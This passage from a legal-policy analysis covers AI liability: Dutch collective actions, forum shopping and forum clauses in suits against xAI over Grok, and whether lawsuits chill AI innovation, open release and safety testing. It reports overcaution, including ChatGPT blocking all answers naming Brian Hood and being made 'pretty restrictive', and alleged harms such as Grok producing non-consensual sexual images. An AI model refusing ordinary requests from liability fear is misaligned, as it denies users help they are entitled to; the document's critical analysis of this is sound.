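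*Five years of WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), the official evaluation of the law, found 95 actions between January 2020 and April 2025, or about 18 a year, which seems to be fewer than before the law. None had produced a collective award of damages, and only ten of the ordinary actions had been found admissible. *From collective harm to redress* (2026), a report by BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, found that the admissibility stage alone took 554 days on average, before any appeal.

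Rijnhout and colleagues also found no sign so far that WAMCA attracts foreign parties, yet Freshfields' *Five years on* (2025) calls the Netherlands a leading European forum for cross-border class actions. Both can be right, because the defendants are often foreign but the people they are said to have harmed mostly live in the Netherlands, and Article 7(2) is meant to let people sue at home. Kramer was one of the evaluation's researchers, so the evaluation's findings and her praise for the Apple ruling are not fully independent.

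### Who pays for a group claim

Foundations have to pay lawyers during those 554 days and afterwards, but Osborne Clarke's *Litigation funding in class actions under the WAMCA* notes that they often lack the money. They turn to litigation funders, investors who cover the costs of a suit in return for a share of any proceeds. A funder may prefer a quick settlement when the victims would do better to wait, or a large payment when the victims most need the company to change its product.

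WAMCA therefore bars the foundation's directors from having a profit motive and requires the foundation to keep sufficient control over the suit and any settlement. The EU's Representative Actions Directive has similar safeguards and forbids funders from backing a suit against their own competitors. But Rijnhout and colleagues found that Dutch lawyers and judges are unsure how much control is sufficient, and the researchers suggest a model funding agreement. Freshfields adds that it is unclear how large a share a funder may take.

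Ireland has been much stricter. Its Supreme Court confirmed in 2017 that investors with no other interest in a case may not fund it for profit. So although claimants can most easily sue the big technology companies in Ireland, a large group would struggle to pay for the suit there.

### State and federal courts in the United States

American claimants can choose among states and between state and federal courts, within limits. A company can face any claim in a state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, but in other states it can face only claims connected to what it did there. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the US Supreme Court stopped 592 people from other states from joining 86 Californians in a California suit against a drug company based on the East Coast. That limit does little to stop people from other states from suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or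 Meta in California, because all four have their headquarters there.

A defendant can often move a case from state to federal court when the two sides come from different states, but normally not if it was sued in its home state. A family from Florida that sues OpenAI in a San Francisco state court can therefore usually stay there. One attraction of state court is that nine of twelve jurors can decide a civil case in California, while a federal jury must normally be unanimous. Companies can usually move large class actions to federal court, even when they are sued in their home state.

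Once many similar suits are filed, someone other than the parties picks the judge. In federal multidistrict litigation, a panel of seven judges chooses the court, and cases that don't settle return to their original courts for trial. In California's coordinated proceedings, the coordinating judge can also hold the trials. The claimant's choice is then between the federal and California systems. That choice can matter a great deal. For example, a state and a federal judge disagreed about school districts' claims against social media companies.

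Claimants from abroad have started to use these courts too. The Tumbler Ridge families, who live in Canada, and the Habib family, who live in Lebanon, both sued in San Francisco. In 1978, Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering at an amount that is now somewhat more than C$400,000 after inflation. British Columbia law also allows bereaved families no damages for grief. A San Francisco court might still apply Canadian law to the damages. OpenAI could also argue that a Canadian court would be more convenient, and American judges give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court. The Tumbler Ridge families' best answer is that OpenAI decided in San Francisco not to report the shooter, so the witnesses and documents are there.

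### Defendants choose courts too

Companies can choose a court before any dispute arises by naming it in a forum clause in their terms of service. In 2013, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to enforce a valid forum clause in all but exceptional cases, so most disputes over these clauses are about whether the user agreed to them.

Since November 2024, the social media platform X has required users to sue it in the Northern District of Texas, though its headquarters are outside that district. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the district's few federal judges in Fort Worth include Reed O'Connor, who has presided over two suits related to Elon Musk and whose 2023 financial disclosure listed Tesla stock. Law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that the company was "doing a form of judge shopping". X did not explain its choice.

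The most important test so far is the proposed class action in San José against xAI over its chatbot, Grok. Four people say Grok made sexual images of them without their consent. Three of them use X, one of whom posted an ordinary photo on 2 January 2026 and found the next day that Grok had publicly posted a sexualised version. The fourth, who is not alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child.

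xAI asked the court to send the case to Texas, or to pause it during related criminal proceedings. It said that the three X users had each clicked "Got it" twice on a notice about new terms and had kept using their accounts. Their lawyers answered that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. One of the three had also joined in 2009, under terms that did not bind users to later changes. In September, the judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The ruling keeps the claims together in California, but whether xAI is liable remains open.

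In August, another San José judge had refused to move a privacy suit against xAI to Texas. PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026) reports that the notice of the terms was in grey type at the bottom of a black screen, far from the sign-up buttons. Five earlier rulings had enforced similar clauses for xAI or X, but the judge distinguished them because in some the claimants admitted having seen the terms, and in others the notice was more prominent.

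In one of the five, Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who says Grok made sexual images of her, sued in New York in January 2026. xAI responded by suing her in Texas for breaking its terms, the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review (2026) reports. Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). A New York judge enforced the forum clause in June, and in July the court also refused to pause the move to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). People with similar complaints about the same product may therefore end up in different courts because of what each saw on a screen years earlier.

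An arbitration clause goes further, because it moves the dispute from court to a private arbitrator. Companies usually combine it with a class waiver, which requires each customer to bring a claim alone. Since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), states have had little power to forbid the combination. In *Rose v. X.AI*, a subscriber says that Grok's paid version renewed without clear notice and charged him $30 a month for three months, a loss too small to sue over alone. In October 2026, a federal judge in California refused to send the case to arbitration, again because the sign-up page did not show the terms clearly enough, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026).

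These wins for claimants are fragile, because a checkbox that users must tick would probably have made xAI's clauses binding, and any company can add one. Even when a clause is valid, where the user lives can still matter. Bloomberg Law's *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California* (2025) reports that a judge refused to send Californians suing OnlyFans to English courts because that would weaken their right to bring a class action, but that three claimants from elsewhere failed.

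EU law gives companies much less freedom to choose the court. Under Brussels I, a clause signed before the dispute generally cannot take away a consumer's right to sue at home, and courts often treat compulsory arbitration of consumer claims as unfair. In both systems, people who never agreed to the contract, such as those who never signed up for Grok, have the best position.

### One harm in three places

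Suppose a San Francisco company serves Europe through a subsidiary in Dublin. Strangers use the company's image tool to make sexual pictures of 1,000 people in the Netherlands, 1,000 in Ireland and 1,000 in California. None of the victims has used the tool, so its terms do not apply to them.

| | Netherlands | Ireland | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | A foundation, for everyone who does not opt out; any victim alone | Each victim; a qualified entity, if the victims count as consumers | One victim for a class; any victim alone |
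| Where | A Dutch court, or Ireland | Ireland | State or federal court in California |
| For what | Order to stop; damages | Order to stop; compensation for proven harm | Order to stop; damages, including a minimum of $1,500 under a state law on sexual deepfakes |
| Main obstacle | Slow admissibility stage; doubt over GDPR damages without authorisation | No opt-out group claim; no commercial funding | Class certification; the company may blame the users who made the images |

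The Dutch victims can get a court order fastest. A court in Amsterdam imposed daily fines over Grok's image generation in March 2026, as PPC Land notes. The Californians have the best chance of winning money, because a minimum award means they don't have to put a figure on their distress. The Irish victims have the weakest position, even though they live where the European company is based. They can't easily join the Dutch action, since their harm did not occur in the Netherlands. They could try suing in San Francisco, but the company would argue that Ireland is the natural place for the case.

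### Does the choice do harm?

Companies complain that different courts will impose different duties. The Dutch order on Meta's feeds, for example, applies only to users in the Netherlands, so Meta may have to keep a separate version for them. A related complaint is that a single court may make policy for everyone. The nonprofits that want to freeze frontier development have asked one San Francisco judge to decide a question that affects the whole world.

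The two complaints conflict, because gathering cases before one judge makes the rulings more consistent but gives that judge more power. When courts disagree, the first few cases can serve as tests, and a higher court can then choose between worked-out answers. Concentration also builds expertise. The two judges in the social media litigation have spent years on how apps affect teenagers, and a judge who sees one such case in a decade could not have the same expertise.

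Appeals courts can also correct the worst choices of court. In April 2026, one ordered a Texas judge to send an antitrust suit against Google to California because the judge gave too much weight to how long cases take to reach trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Split Fifth Circuit Sends Google Antitrust Lawsuit Out of Texas* (2026).

The more serious objection is that lawyers and funders pick cases for the fees. A funder looks for a large group and a predictable sum per person, which a claim over subscription charges is more likely to offer than one over a neglected safety test. In *Collective Action in the Netherlands*, ECIPE, a Brussels think tank critical of mass litigation, expects the new product liability rules and WAMCA together to bring many more such suits.

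The Dutch record offers limited support for this so far. Rijnhout and colleagues classified 29 full actions as non-commercial, meaning they cannot seek damages, and 25 as ordinary. They found no claim that served purely commercial interests at the group's expense. But the Dutch system has not yet paid out any collective damages, so its record cannot show how funders behave when there is money to divide.

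Some claimants can sue only in a favourable court or not at all. The Irish victims in the example have a right to compensation but no affordable way to pursue it as a group. If they found a way to sue in a Dutch or Californian court, they would be forum shopping, but mainly to use a right they already have. The case for stopping them is weak unless Ireland first offers them a better way to pursue their claims.

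### Courts compared with regulators

Companies can also influence which regulator they get, as they do under the GDPR by choosing where to put their main EU office. Low taxes and the English language probably drew technology companies to Ireland more than the hope of lenient supervision, since many arrived years before the GDPR. Whatever the companies' motives, complainants in every member state had to wait when the Irish authority was slow.

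A claimant's choice of court does less damage than that. It affects one dispute, the defendant can contest it, and a bad ruling in Amsterdam does not stop a court in Berlin from reaching a better one. The resulting inconsistency is easier to repair than years without enforcement.

American arbitration clauses with class waivers are probably worse than a slow lead authority. In both cases the company chooses once for all its users, but a slow regulator may eventually act, whereas a valid waiver can end small claims for good. Where the legislature has left enforcement to private suits, as California largely did with companion chatbots, such a clause could mean that nobody enforces the company's duty to many of its users.

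The AI Act leaves companies less room to choose their regulator than the GDPR does, because national authorities police their own markets. But if the AI Office is slow to act on general-purpose models, no other regulator can step in, so a claimant's freedom to find a national court willing to hear the case matters more.

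## Do lawsuits discourage useful AI work and safety research?

The more easily claimants can find a willing court, the more reason a company has to avoid anything that might lead to a suit. Liability works as intended when a company drops a product that would have done more harm than good. A chilling effect occurs when people abandon lawful and useful activity for fear of being sued. That would add to the harm from the wasteful suits that the Progressive Policy Institute complains about.

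The threat of lawsuits could do harm by leading AI companies to offer fewer useful products, stop publishing their models' weights, make their models refuse more questions, or test less for dangers because claimants could use the results in court. Economists have measured the first reaction in other industries, but there is much less evidence on the other three.

### Fewer useful products

The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993) studied large American manufacturers in the 1980s, using their spending on liability insurance to measure their exposure to lawsuits. Companies with higher liability costs innovated more at low and moderate cost levels, but less at very high ones. Average liability costs were associated with 15% more spending on research and development relative to company size. A likely explanation is that the threat of a suit makes a safer product worth inventing, until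 liability costs are so high that leaving the market is cheaper. The study compared different companies rather than following a change in the law, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Nobody knows where AI developers fall in this range, though small ones may reach the harmful level sooner now that many insurers exclude AI damage.

The clearest evidence of a chilling effect comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had the money to pay. Suppliers of polymers and silicone responded by withdrawing from the entire implant market. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) found that implant patenting fell by 36% relative to patenting of other medical devices. That figure leaves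 out the jaw and breast implants that had led to the lawsuits. The paper estimates that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any injuries those devices might have caused. In 1998, Congress shielded suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

DuPont earned little of its revenue from implants, so it could easily give them up, and its own patenting did not fall. A developer of general-purpose models is in a similar position when small firms build specialised tools on its model. Suppose a start-up pays $200,000 a year for access to a model, which it uses to advise patients about their medicines. The tool prevents $5 million of harm a year, but its occasional errors would cost the developer $500,000 a year in damages, because the start-up could not pay them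 itself. Unless the start-up can afford a much higher price, the developer will cut it off. The EU's new product liability rules strengthen the incentive to do so by letting a victim recover the full loss from either firm.

Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. But DuPont sold a raw material and left implant makers to test their products, while an AI developer decides how its model behaves and can often make it safer.

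Lawsuits against the manufacturers themselves seem to have done less damage. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Mass litigation over a type of device lasted about seven years on average, and during that time a defendant was about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. Its other products were unaffected, its patenting did not slow, and its applications recovered soon after the litigation ended. Devices introduced during and after the litigation were also safer. AI companies might respond similarly, but a temporary slowdown could matter more for them because seven years covers several generations of models.

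Shareholder suits may especially burden successful inventors. Kempf and Spalt (2020), in *Attracting the Sharks*, estimated the value of companies' patents from the rise in the share price when the patent office granted them. A company whose new patents were worth one standard deviation more was 0.34 percentage points more likely to face a weak class action, compared with an average chance of 1.0%. Research spending made no such difference, so lawyers seem to target successful companies rather than those whose experiments failed. A weak suit cost the average defendant $109 million in market value when it was filed. Expected settlements could explain at most about $15 million of that loss.

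Kempf and Spalt also studied changes in the judges on federal appeals courts. After a shift equivalent to replacing one Republican appointee with a Democratic one on a three-judge panel, companies in the region filed 14% fewer patents by the fifth year. Democratic appointees tend to be less friendly to business, so the shift should make companies easier to sue. But it could also affect companies in other ways, and Kempf and Spalt cannot tell whether companies were reacting to weak suits or justified ones. They treat dismissal as a sign of a weak suit, which is a rough measure because the 1995 reform made it harder to bring some strong suits as well as weak ones.

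*Courting Innovation* finds that companies in the western states innovated more, especially in high technology, after a ruling made them harder to sue. This appears to be the same 1999 ruling after which Hopkins found more misreporting. If so, protection from lawsuits may have encouraged both innovation and misreporting.

Small aircraft are an example of what can happen when legislators limit liability. American deliveries of general aviation aircraft (a category that includes private planes but not airliners) fell from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to 1,300 in 1993. *Remembering GARA* (AIN, 2024), an aviation news article, says most people saw product liability as a chief reason, because manufacturers still faced suits over planes more than 40 years old. In 1994, Congress barred product liability suits against the makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral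 Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) reports that lawsuits fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, and that Cessna resumed production.

The chance of an accident also fell by about 13.6% once the manufacturer's liability for a plane ended, according to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a blog post by Tabarrok on the published version of the study. A manufacturer can do little to change a plane's design by the time it is 18 years old, so any sudden improvement at that age must come from its owner or pilot. People flew these planes less, especially at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

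Some AI users, like the pilots, have some control over the danger. An employer can check a hiring tool's decisions, and a programmer can review an agent's code. But a teenager attached to a chatbot has much less control, and a hospital that criminals attack with someone else's model has almost none. Removing liability in those cases would weaken the developer's reason to be careful without making the victim much safer.

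### The Illinois biometric privacy law

Illinois has run the fullest test of private enforcement of a technology rule. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to inform people and get their written consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of the face, hand or eye. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, and the Act assigns no regulator to enforce it.

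Few people sued under the Act in its early years. Then a mother sued the theme park company Six Flags for taking her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass without proper consent. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously held that she did not have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. The ruling made the Act easy to enforce and encouraged many more suits, often by workers whose employers used fingerprint scanners as time clocks.

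The Illinois Supreme Court then had to decide how to count violations. Workers at the fast-food chain White Castle scanned their fingerprints repeatedly to use the company's computers. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023), the court ruled 4–3 that every scan without consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that up to 9,500 workers could claim more than $17 billion, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. At $5,000 a scan, 9,500 workers would reach that total after only about 360 scans each.

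The majority answered that trial judges could award a smaller sum that deterred violations "without destroying a defendant's business", a passage highlighted in Crowell & Moring's *Ill. BIPA Rulings Highlight Safety Valve For Defendants* (2023). White Castle settled in 2024 for about $9.4 million, roughly $1,000 per worker before lawyers' fees. But a company that can't predict what a judge will award has good reason to settle even a weak claim.

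In August 2024, Illinois changed its biometric privacy law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same data from the same person in the same way commits only one violation. Under that rule, White Castle's maximum damages would have been $47.5 million instead of $17 billion. Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively* reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to pending cases.

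Some companies kept products out of Illinois. In 2018, Google did not offer residents an app feature that matched selfies to paintings, and Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo there because it recognised faces. Neither was a great loss. But Google could have asked the feature's users for consent, so it may have feared the damages more than the work of complying. Complying is harder for some other products. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Illinois Supreme Court Authorizes Biometric Lawsuits Without Any Allegation of Harm* (2019), points out that a photo service cannot get consent from every stranger in its users' pictures. Supporters of the Act would reply that those strangers are among the people it protects.

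The lawsuits also changed practices that many people objected to. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a claim over using face recognition to suggest names for people in photos. In November 2021, it said it would shut the system down worldwide and delete more than a billion people's face data, though it cited uncertainty about regulation rather than the suit. Clearview AI, which had built a face-search engine from billions of online photos, settled with civil liberties groups in 2022 by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. Employers can usually comply with a simple consent form, which the amendment lets workers sign electronically, according to Law360's *Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (2026).

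Business groups still object that people can sue without being hurt. The Institute for Legal Reform (2026), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, blames the courts' rulings for "no-injury lawsuits and extraordinary statutory damages". The amendment addresses much of the complaint about damages but not the one about no-injury lawsuits. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, does require an injury, but it leaves open a similar question about how to count violations when a chatbot misses break reminders. Legislators could add a sentence to the law to settle this before a court has to.

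Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, opposes all technology-specific statutes, arguing that they suppress experiments and protect large incumbents, while general tort and contract law can adapt to new inventions. Illinois's experience partly supports this argument, since ordinary tort law would never have produced a $17 billion claim over fingerprint scans. But tort law would also have given most of the workers no claim, and their employers much less reason to ask for consent.

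### Less open release of models

Liability could discourage developers from publishing model weights because they cannot recall or repair downloaded copies. Developers could face suits over an old model for decades, as aircraft makers did before 1994. A university that earns nothing from a release would have little reason to take that risk. If it withheld the weights, outside safety researchers would lose a model they could examine without the developer's permission.

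Time limits and exemptions can reduce this problem. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would end a developer's liability for released weights after five years, similar to the 18-year limit Congress set for aircraft. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for that product.

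Liability can also encourage open release, because harm from a downloaded model is harder to trace to its developer. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence partly corrects this, since a jury may find the developer careless for choosing the riskier form of release. Strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness, so open release makes the developer harder to trace without adding that risk. No published study seems to have measured whether liability leads to more or fewer open models, and the effect probably differs between universities and large companies.

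### More cautious answers

People can sue over a harmful answer but rarely over a refusal, so liability gives a company more reason to prevent harmful answers than to prevent refusals. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped responding when a conversation included the name Brian Hood. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. The block stopped the false statement, but also true statements about him and anyone else with his name.

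In October 2025, about seven weeks after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" to be careful about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many users without mental health problems. His account supports the concern about overcautious answers, though OpenAI was also under pressure from regulators and the press at the time.

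Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, describe what users can lose if fear of liability leads a provider to withdraw an AI legal adviser. In their example, a man wants a refund for a $50 flight that the airline cancelled. A lawyer would cost $500, so he would have little reason to sue, but a $10 AI adviser makes the claim worthwhile. Without the adviser, the airline keeps his money. Amir and colleagues warn that when courts judge care by industry custom, a new method may look careless merely because it is unusual, which can make companies more cautious. They also recognise that bad legal advice can ruin the person who receives it, and they prefer insurance to leaving users unprotected.

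Companies also argue that liability for a chatbot's words violates the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has long worried that fear of punishment leads people to censor themselves. In *Smith v. California* (1959), it struck down a rule that made booksellers criminally liable for obscene books even if they did not know the contents, reasoning that booksellers would then sell only books they had inspected. An AI company can make a similar argument against strict liability, since it cannot read every answer before the user does.

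But American courts do not protect all speech that leads to injury. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road and killed him. The California Supreme Court upheld a negligence verdict against the station and rejected its First Amendment defence. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), however, a California appeals court dismissed a suit by the parents of a young man who killed himself after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music. The court distinguished *Weirum* partly because the station had urged listeners to act immediately during a live broadcast.

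Like the radio station, a chatbot responds in real time, and it also addresses one person's situation directly. That should help the families in the California cases against OpenAI, at least where the chatbot encouraged a particular act. A general discussion of death would be more like the songs. In Florida, Judge Conway left the question open in the Character.AI case and let claims about the app's design proceed. Courts can similarly limit the burden on speech by focusing on features such as age checks and crisis alerts rather than the ideas a chatbot expresses.

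### Less safety testing

A company that investigates a danger creates records that a claimant can obtain. Ramakrishnan explains that these records can help prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk, which can expose it to punitive damages. Companies in other industries have the same reason not to investigate, but regulators can require car and chemical makers to test or report. AI developers have fewer such duties, so they risk less by not investigating.

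Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot makes some users' delusions worse. Unless the developer fixes the problem, ten users will each suffer $4 million in harm. A study would confirm the danger, and a fix would then cost $15 million. Only one of the ten users could prove a claim without the study, but all ten could with it. This example leaves out punitive damages and the cost of the study. The developer has three choices.

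| Choice | Cost of the fix | Damages | Total cost to the developer | Harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do no study | $0 | $4 million | $4 million | $40 million |
| Do the study and fix the problem | $15 million | $0 | $15 million | $0 |
| Do the study and leave the problem | $0 | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |

The developer would fix the problem if it did the study. But it saves $11 million by skipping the study, and users suffer $40 million of harm as a result.

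AI developers do test their models, and testing can help them in court. Ramakrishnan found no case in which a developer, sued over a model's dangerous behaviour, argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead argue that they took reasonable precautions, and they need evidence to show it. OpenAI's defence in the Raine case, for example, relies on the tests it ran before releasing GPT-4o. Test records are therefore most damaging to a company that finds a problem and does not fix it.

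Some companies appear to respond to legal risk by controlling their research. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. They said this began after Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. The allegations are unproven, but Meta had a motive, since its internal research later became important evidence in lawsuits over social media.

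Telling the public about a danger can also attract lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration kept some reports of injuries and malfunctions involving about 100 types of medical device out of its public database. Galasso and Luo found that whether information about such incidents was public substantially affected how likely lawsuits were. California's SB 53 reduces this risk by exempting developers' incident reports from the state's public records law, though claimants may still be able to get them through discovery.

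### How the law could protect testing

Courts and legislatures could punish developers for not investigating whether their products cause harm. A company that deliberately avoids learning about a serious danger may already owe punitive damages if a jury finds that it consciously ignored the risk. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider additional damages when a developer injures someone and either did not take reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm or did not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to hire such investigators. In the delusion example, the one successful claimant would have to receive more than $11 million in additional damages for the study to be cheaper than skipping it.

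Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would help much, even though a claimant would no longer need records showing that the developer was careless. Evidence of wrongdoing would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that the product caused the injury would become even more costly to the developer, because the developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care.

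A legal duty to test would remove the first choice in the table, because the developer would have to do the study. Fixing the problem would then be cheaper than leaving it. This is one reason Ramakrishnan wants regulation alongside tort law. The frontier safety laws move toward such a duty, but SB 53 mostly holds developers to the tests they have chosen to promise.

Legislators could also bar claimants from using some safety research as evidence. In the example, that protection alone would not help users. The developer could run the study without increasing its legal risk, but would still save $11 million by ignoring the result. Protection works better if the developer must report its findings to a regulator or act on them.

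The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives American hospitals a limited form of this protection. Claimants generally cannot obtain the analyses of medical errors that hospitals prepare for approved safety organisations, but they can get the patient's medical records. An equivalent for AI could protect a developer's discussion of what went wrong while leaving chat logs and original test results available. This protection would be narrower than a safe harbour, which would shield a company from liability if it followed the rules.

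The law already partly protects companies that fix a product after an injury. In federal court, claimants generally cannot use the fix to prove that the company was careless or that the product was defective. California has a similar rule, but its courts do not apply it to strict product liability claims, which OpenAI faces there. OpenAI might therefore have to explain to a jury why it added parental controls only after Raine died.

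Outside researchers face a different legal risk, because AI companies' terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run. In March 2024, hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Such a promise would encourage independent research without reducing anyone's right to sue over an injury.

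### Too little liability rewards haste

Suppose a company can earn an extra $30 million by releasing a model a month early, but skipping that month of tests adds $50 million to the expected harm. If it pays for none of the harm, it will release the model early. A competitor that finishes its tests may lose customers, so even developers that want to be careful face pressure to hurry.

According to Ramakrishnan, several families suing OpenAI allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by a day, which cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. Studies that count patents or new products don't measure the harm from a rushed release, because they count a hasty product the same as a careful one.

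## What should happen to private suits once a regulator is in place?

A working regulator could order a developer to finish its tests before a release, which few private claimants could do. Private suits might then only add costs, or they might catch violations the regulator misses. Legislators in other fields have taken approaches ranging from abolishing the right to sue to keeping both systems permanently.

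Whether a regulator can replace private suits depends largely on what the suits are for. If a consumer group sues only to make a company label its chatbot, an authority that enforces the labeling rule can replace the suit completely. But a family that sues over a death usually wants compensation, and neither the AI Act nor SB 53 lets an authority award any.

### Ending private suits or controlling them

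On 1 April 1974, New Zealand replaced most injury suits with a public commission that compensated people injured in accidents, whoever was at fault. People injured from then on could no longer sue for compensation. Victims didn't have to prove carelessness under the new scheme, but careless companies paid for the harm they did only through the levies that help fund it.

The equivalent for AI would be a private right that expires when an authority starts work, but it can be difficult to decide when that has happened. Denmark had an AI authority from August 2025, but a year later it still had no supervisor for the labelling duties. If private rights had expired when the authority opened, nobody could have enforced those duties. The private right should therefore end separately for each duty, once an authority has the power and staff to enforce that duty.

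Ending one private right to sue may also leave others open. In 1996, Congress repealed bank customers' right to sue under the Truth in Savings Act, effective 2001, but *Rose v. Bank of America* held that Californians could still sue under their state's Unfair Competition Law.

American environmental law restricts private suits case by case, depending on whether a public enforcer is acting, rather than ending them all on a set date. Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen who wants to sue a polluter must first give the company and the authorities 60 days' notice. If the authorities sue and pursue the case diligently, the citizen can't bring a separate suit. This approach fits a stopgap well, because private claimants can act only where officials don't.

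Its weakness is that a friendly authority can protect a polluter by suing it first and settling on lenient terms. In 1992, an environmental group gave notice that it would sue Laidlaw, which was discharging too much mercury into a South Carolina river. Laidlaw asked the state to sue first, drafted the state's complaint itself and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the group could sue. A federal judge let the group's case proceed because the state had not been diligent, but a court can judge diligence only if it looks closely at the settlement.

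The False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue companies that defraud the US government, gives officials more control. The whistleblower files in secret, and the Justice Department has at least 60 days to investigate, though it often takes years. The department can take over the case, leave it to the whistleblower, settle it or ask the court to dismiss it. The whistleblower generally gets 15–25% of the money recovered if the department takes over and 25–30% if it doesn't. In the 2024 budget year, whistleblowers filed 979 such suits, and the government recovered about $2.4 billion from whistleblower cases. An engineer whose employer lied to a federal agency about a model's safety tests could probably use the Act already.

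The law professor David Freeman Engstrom examined agency control over private suits in *Agencies as Litigation Gatekeepers* (2013). An agency sees many cases and can stop those that would disrupt its policy, but it may also block good cases under political pressure or lack the staff to judge them. Matthew Stephenson, in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2005), suggested letting agencies decide whether a private right to sue should exist, since they know better than legislators where their enforcement falls short. An agency could then allow private suits to enforce AI audit rules while it hired auditors, and stop allowing them later.

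However, an agency that must approve private suits may never do so if it lacks staff. The rule should therefore let a suit proceed unless the agency objects by a deadline. American discrimination law works similarly, which allowed Derek Mobley to sue Workday after a federal agency closed his complaint without acting.

### Waiting for the regulator's finding

A court can also pause a private suit until the regulator decides. EU competition law does this to prevent contradictory rulings, but the wait can be long. HB, an ice cream company, gave Irish shops free use of freezers if they stocked them only with HB products. Mars challenged this in court in 1990 and lost two years later, but in 1998 the European Commission decided that the arrangement was unlawful. During Mars's appeal, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Masterfoods* (2000) that a national court cannot contradict such a decision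 and should normally wait while the company challenges it. HB's challenge finally failed in 2006.

Six years would cover several generations of AI models. A pause does less damage if the court can still order urgent protection and the company must keep its logs.

In a follow-on action, victims use the regulator's finding to claim damages. The European Commission found in 2016 that Europe's main truck makers had colluded for 14 years, and fined them €2.93 billion. Royal Mail and BT, which had bought trucks from DAF, could rely on that finding, so they had to prove only what the collusion had cost them. A British tribunal put that at 5% of the trucks' price in 2023. Under the EU's Damages Directive of 2014, a national competition authority's final decision is also conclusive in that country's courts, and the time limit for suing stops running during the investigation.

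This would solve a large problem for AI claimants, who can seldom afford to investigate a laboratory. But follow-on suits depend on the regulator's findings, so they can't fill the gap left when it has found nothing. The AI Act doesn't make an authority's findings binding in damages cases, but the Representative Actions Directive lets consumers who seek compensation use a final decision against the same company as evidence.

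Permanent dual enforcement keeps private suits fully available alongside the regulator, as American law does for securities fraud and prescription drugs. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost part of her arm after a clinic injected a nausea drug in a dangerous way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drug's warning label, but the Supreme Court let her keep her $6.7 million award. The Court reasoned that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits could reveal dangers the agency had missed. The drawback is that a company can follow the regulator's instructions and still lose in court.

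The EU has in effect chosen dual enforcement for AI. The AI Act leaves existing rights to compensation intact, and consumer groups keep their right to seek injunctions after national authorities start work.

### Does obeying the rules protect a company?

If private suits continue alongside the regulator, courts have to decide whether complying with its rules is a complete defence, evidence that the company was careful, or irrelevant.

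Suppose a developer meets an official standard that still leaves $100 million of expected harm. A further safeguard would cost $25 million and reduce the expected harm to $40 million, so society would gain $35 million. Assume every victim sues.

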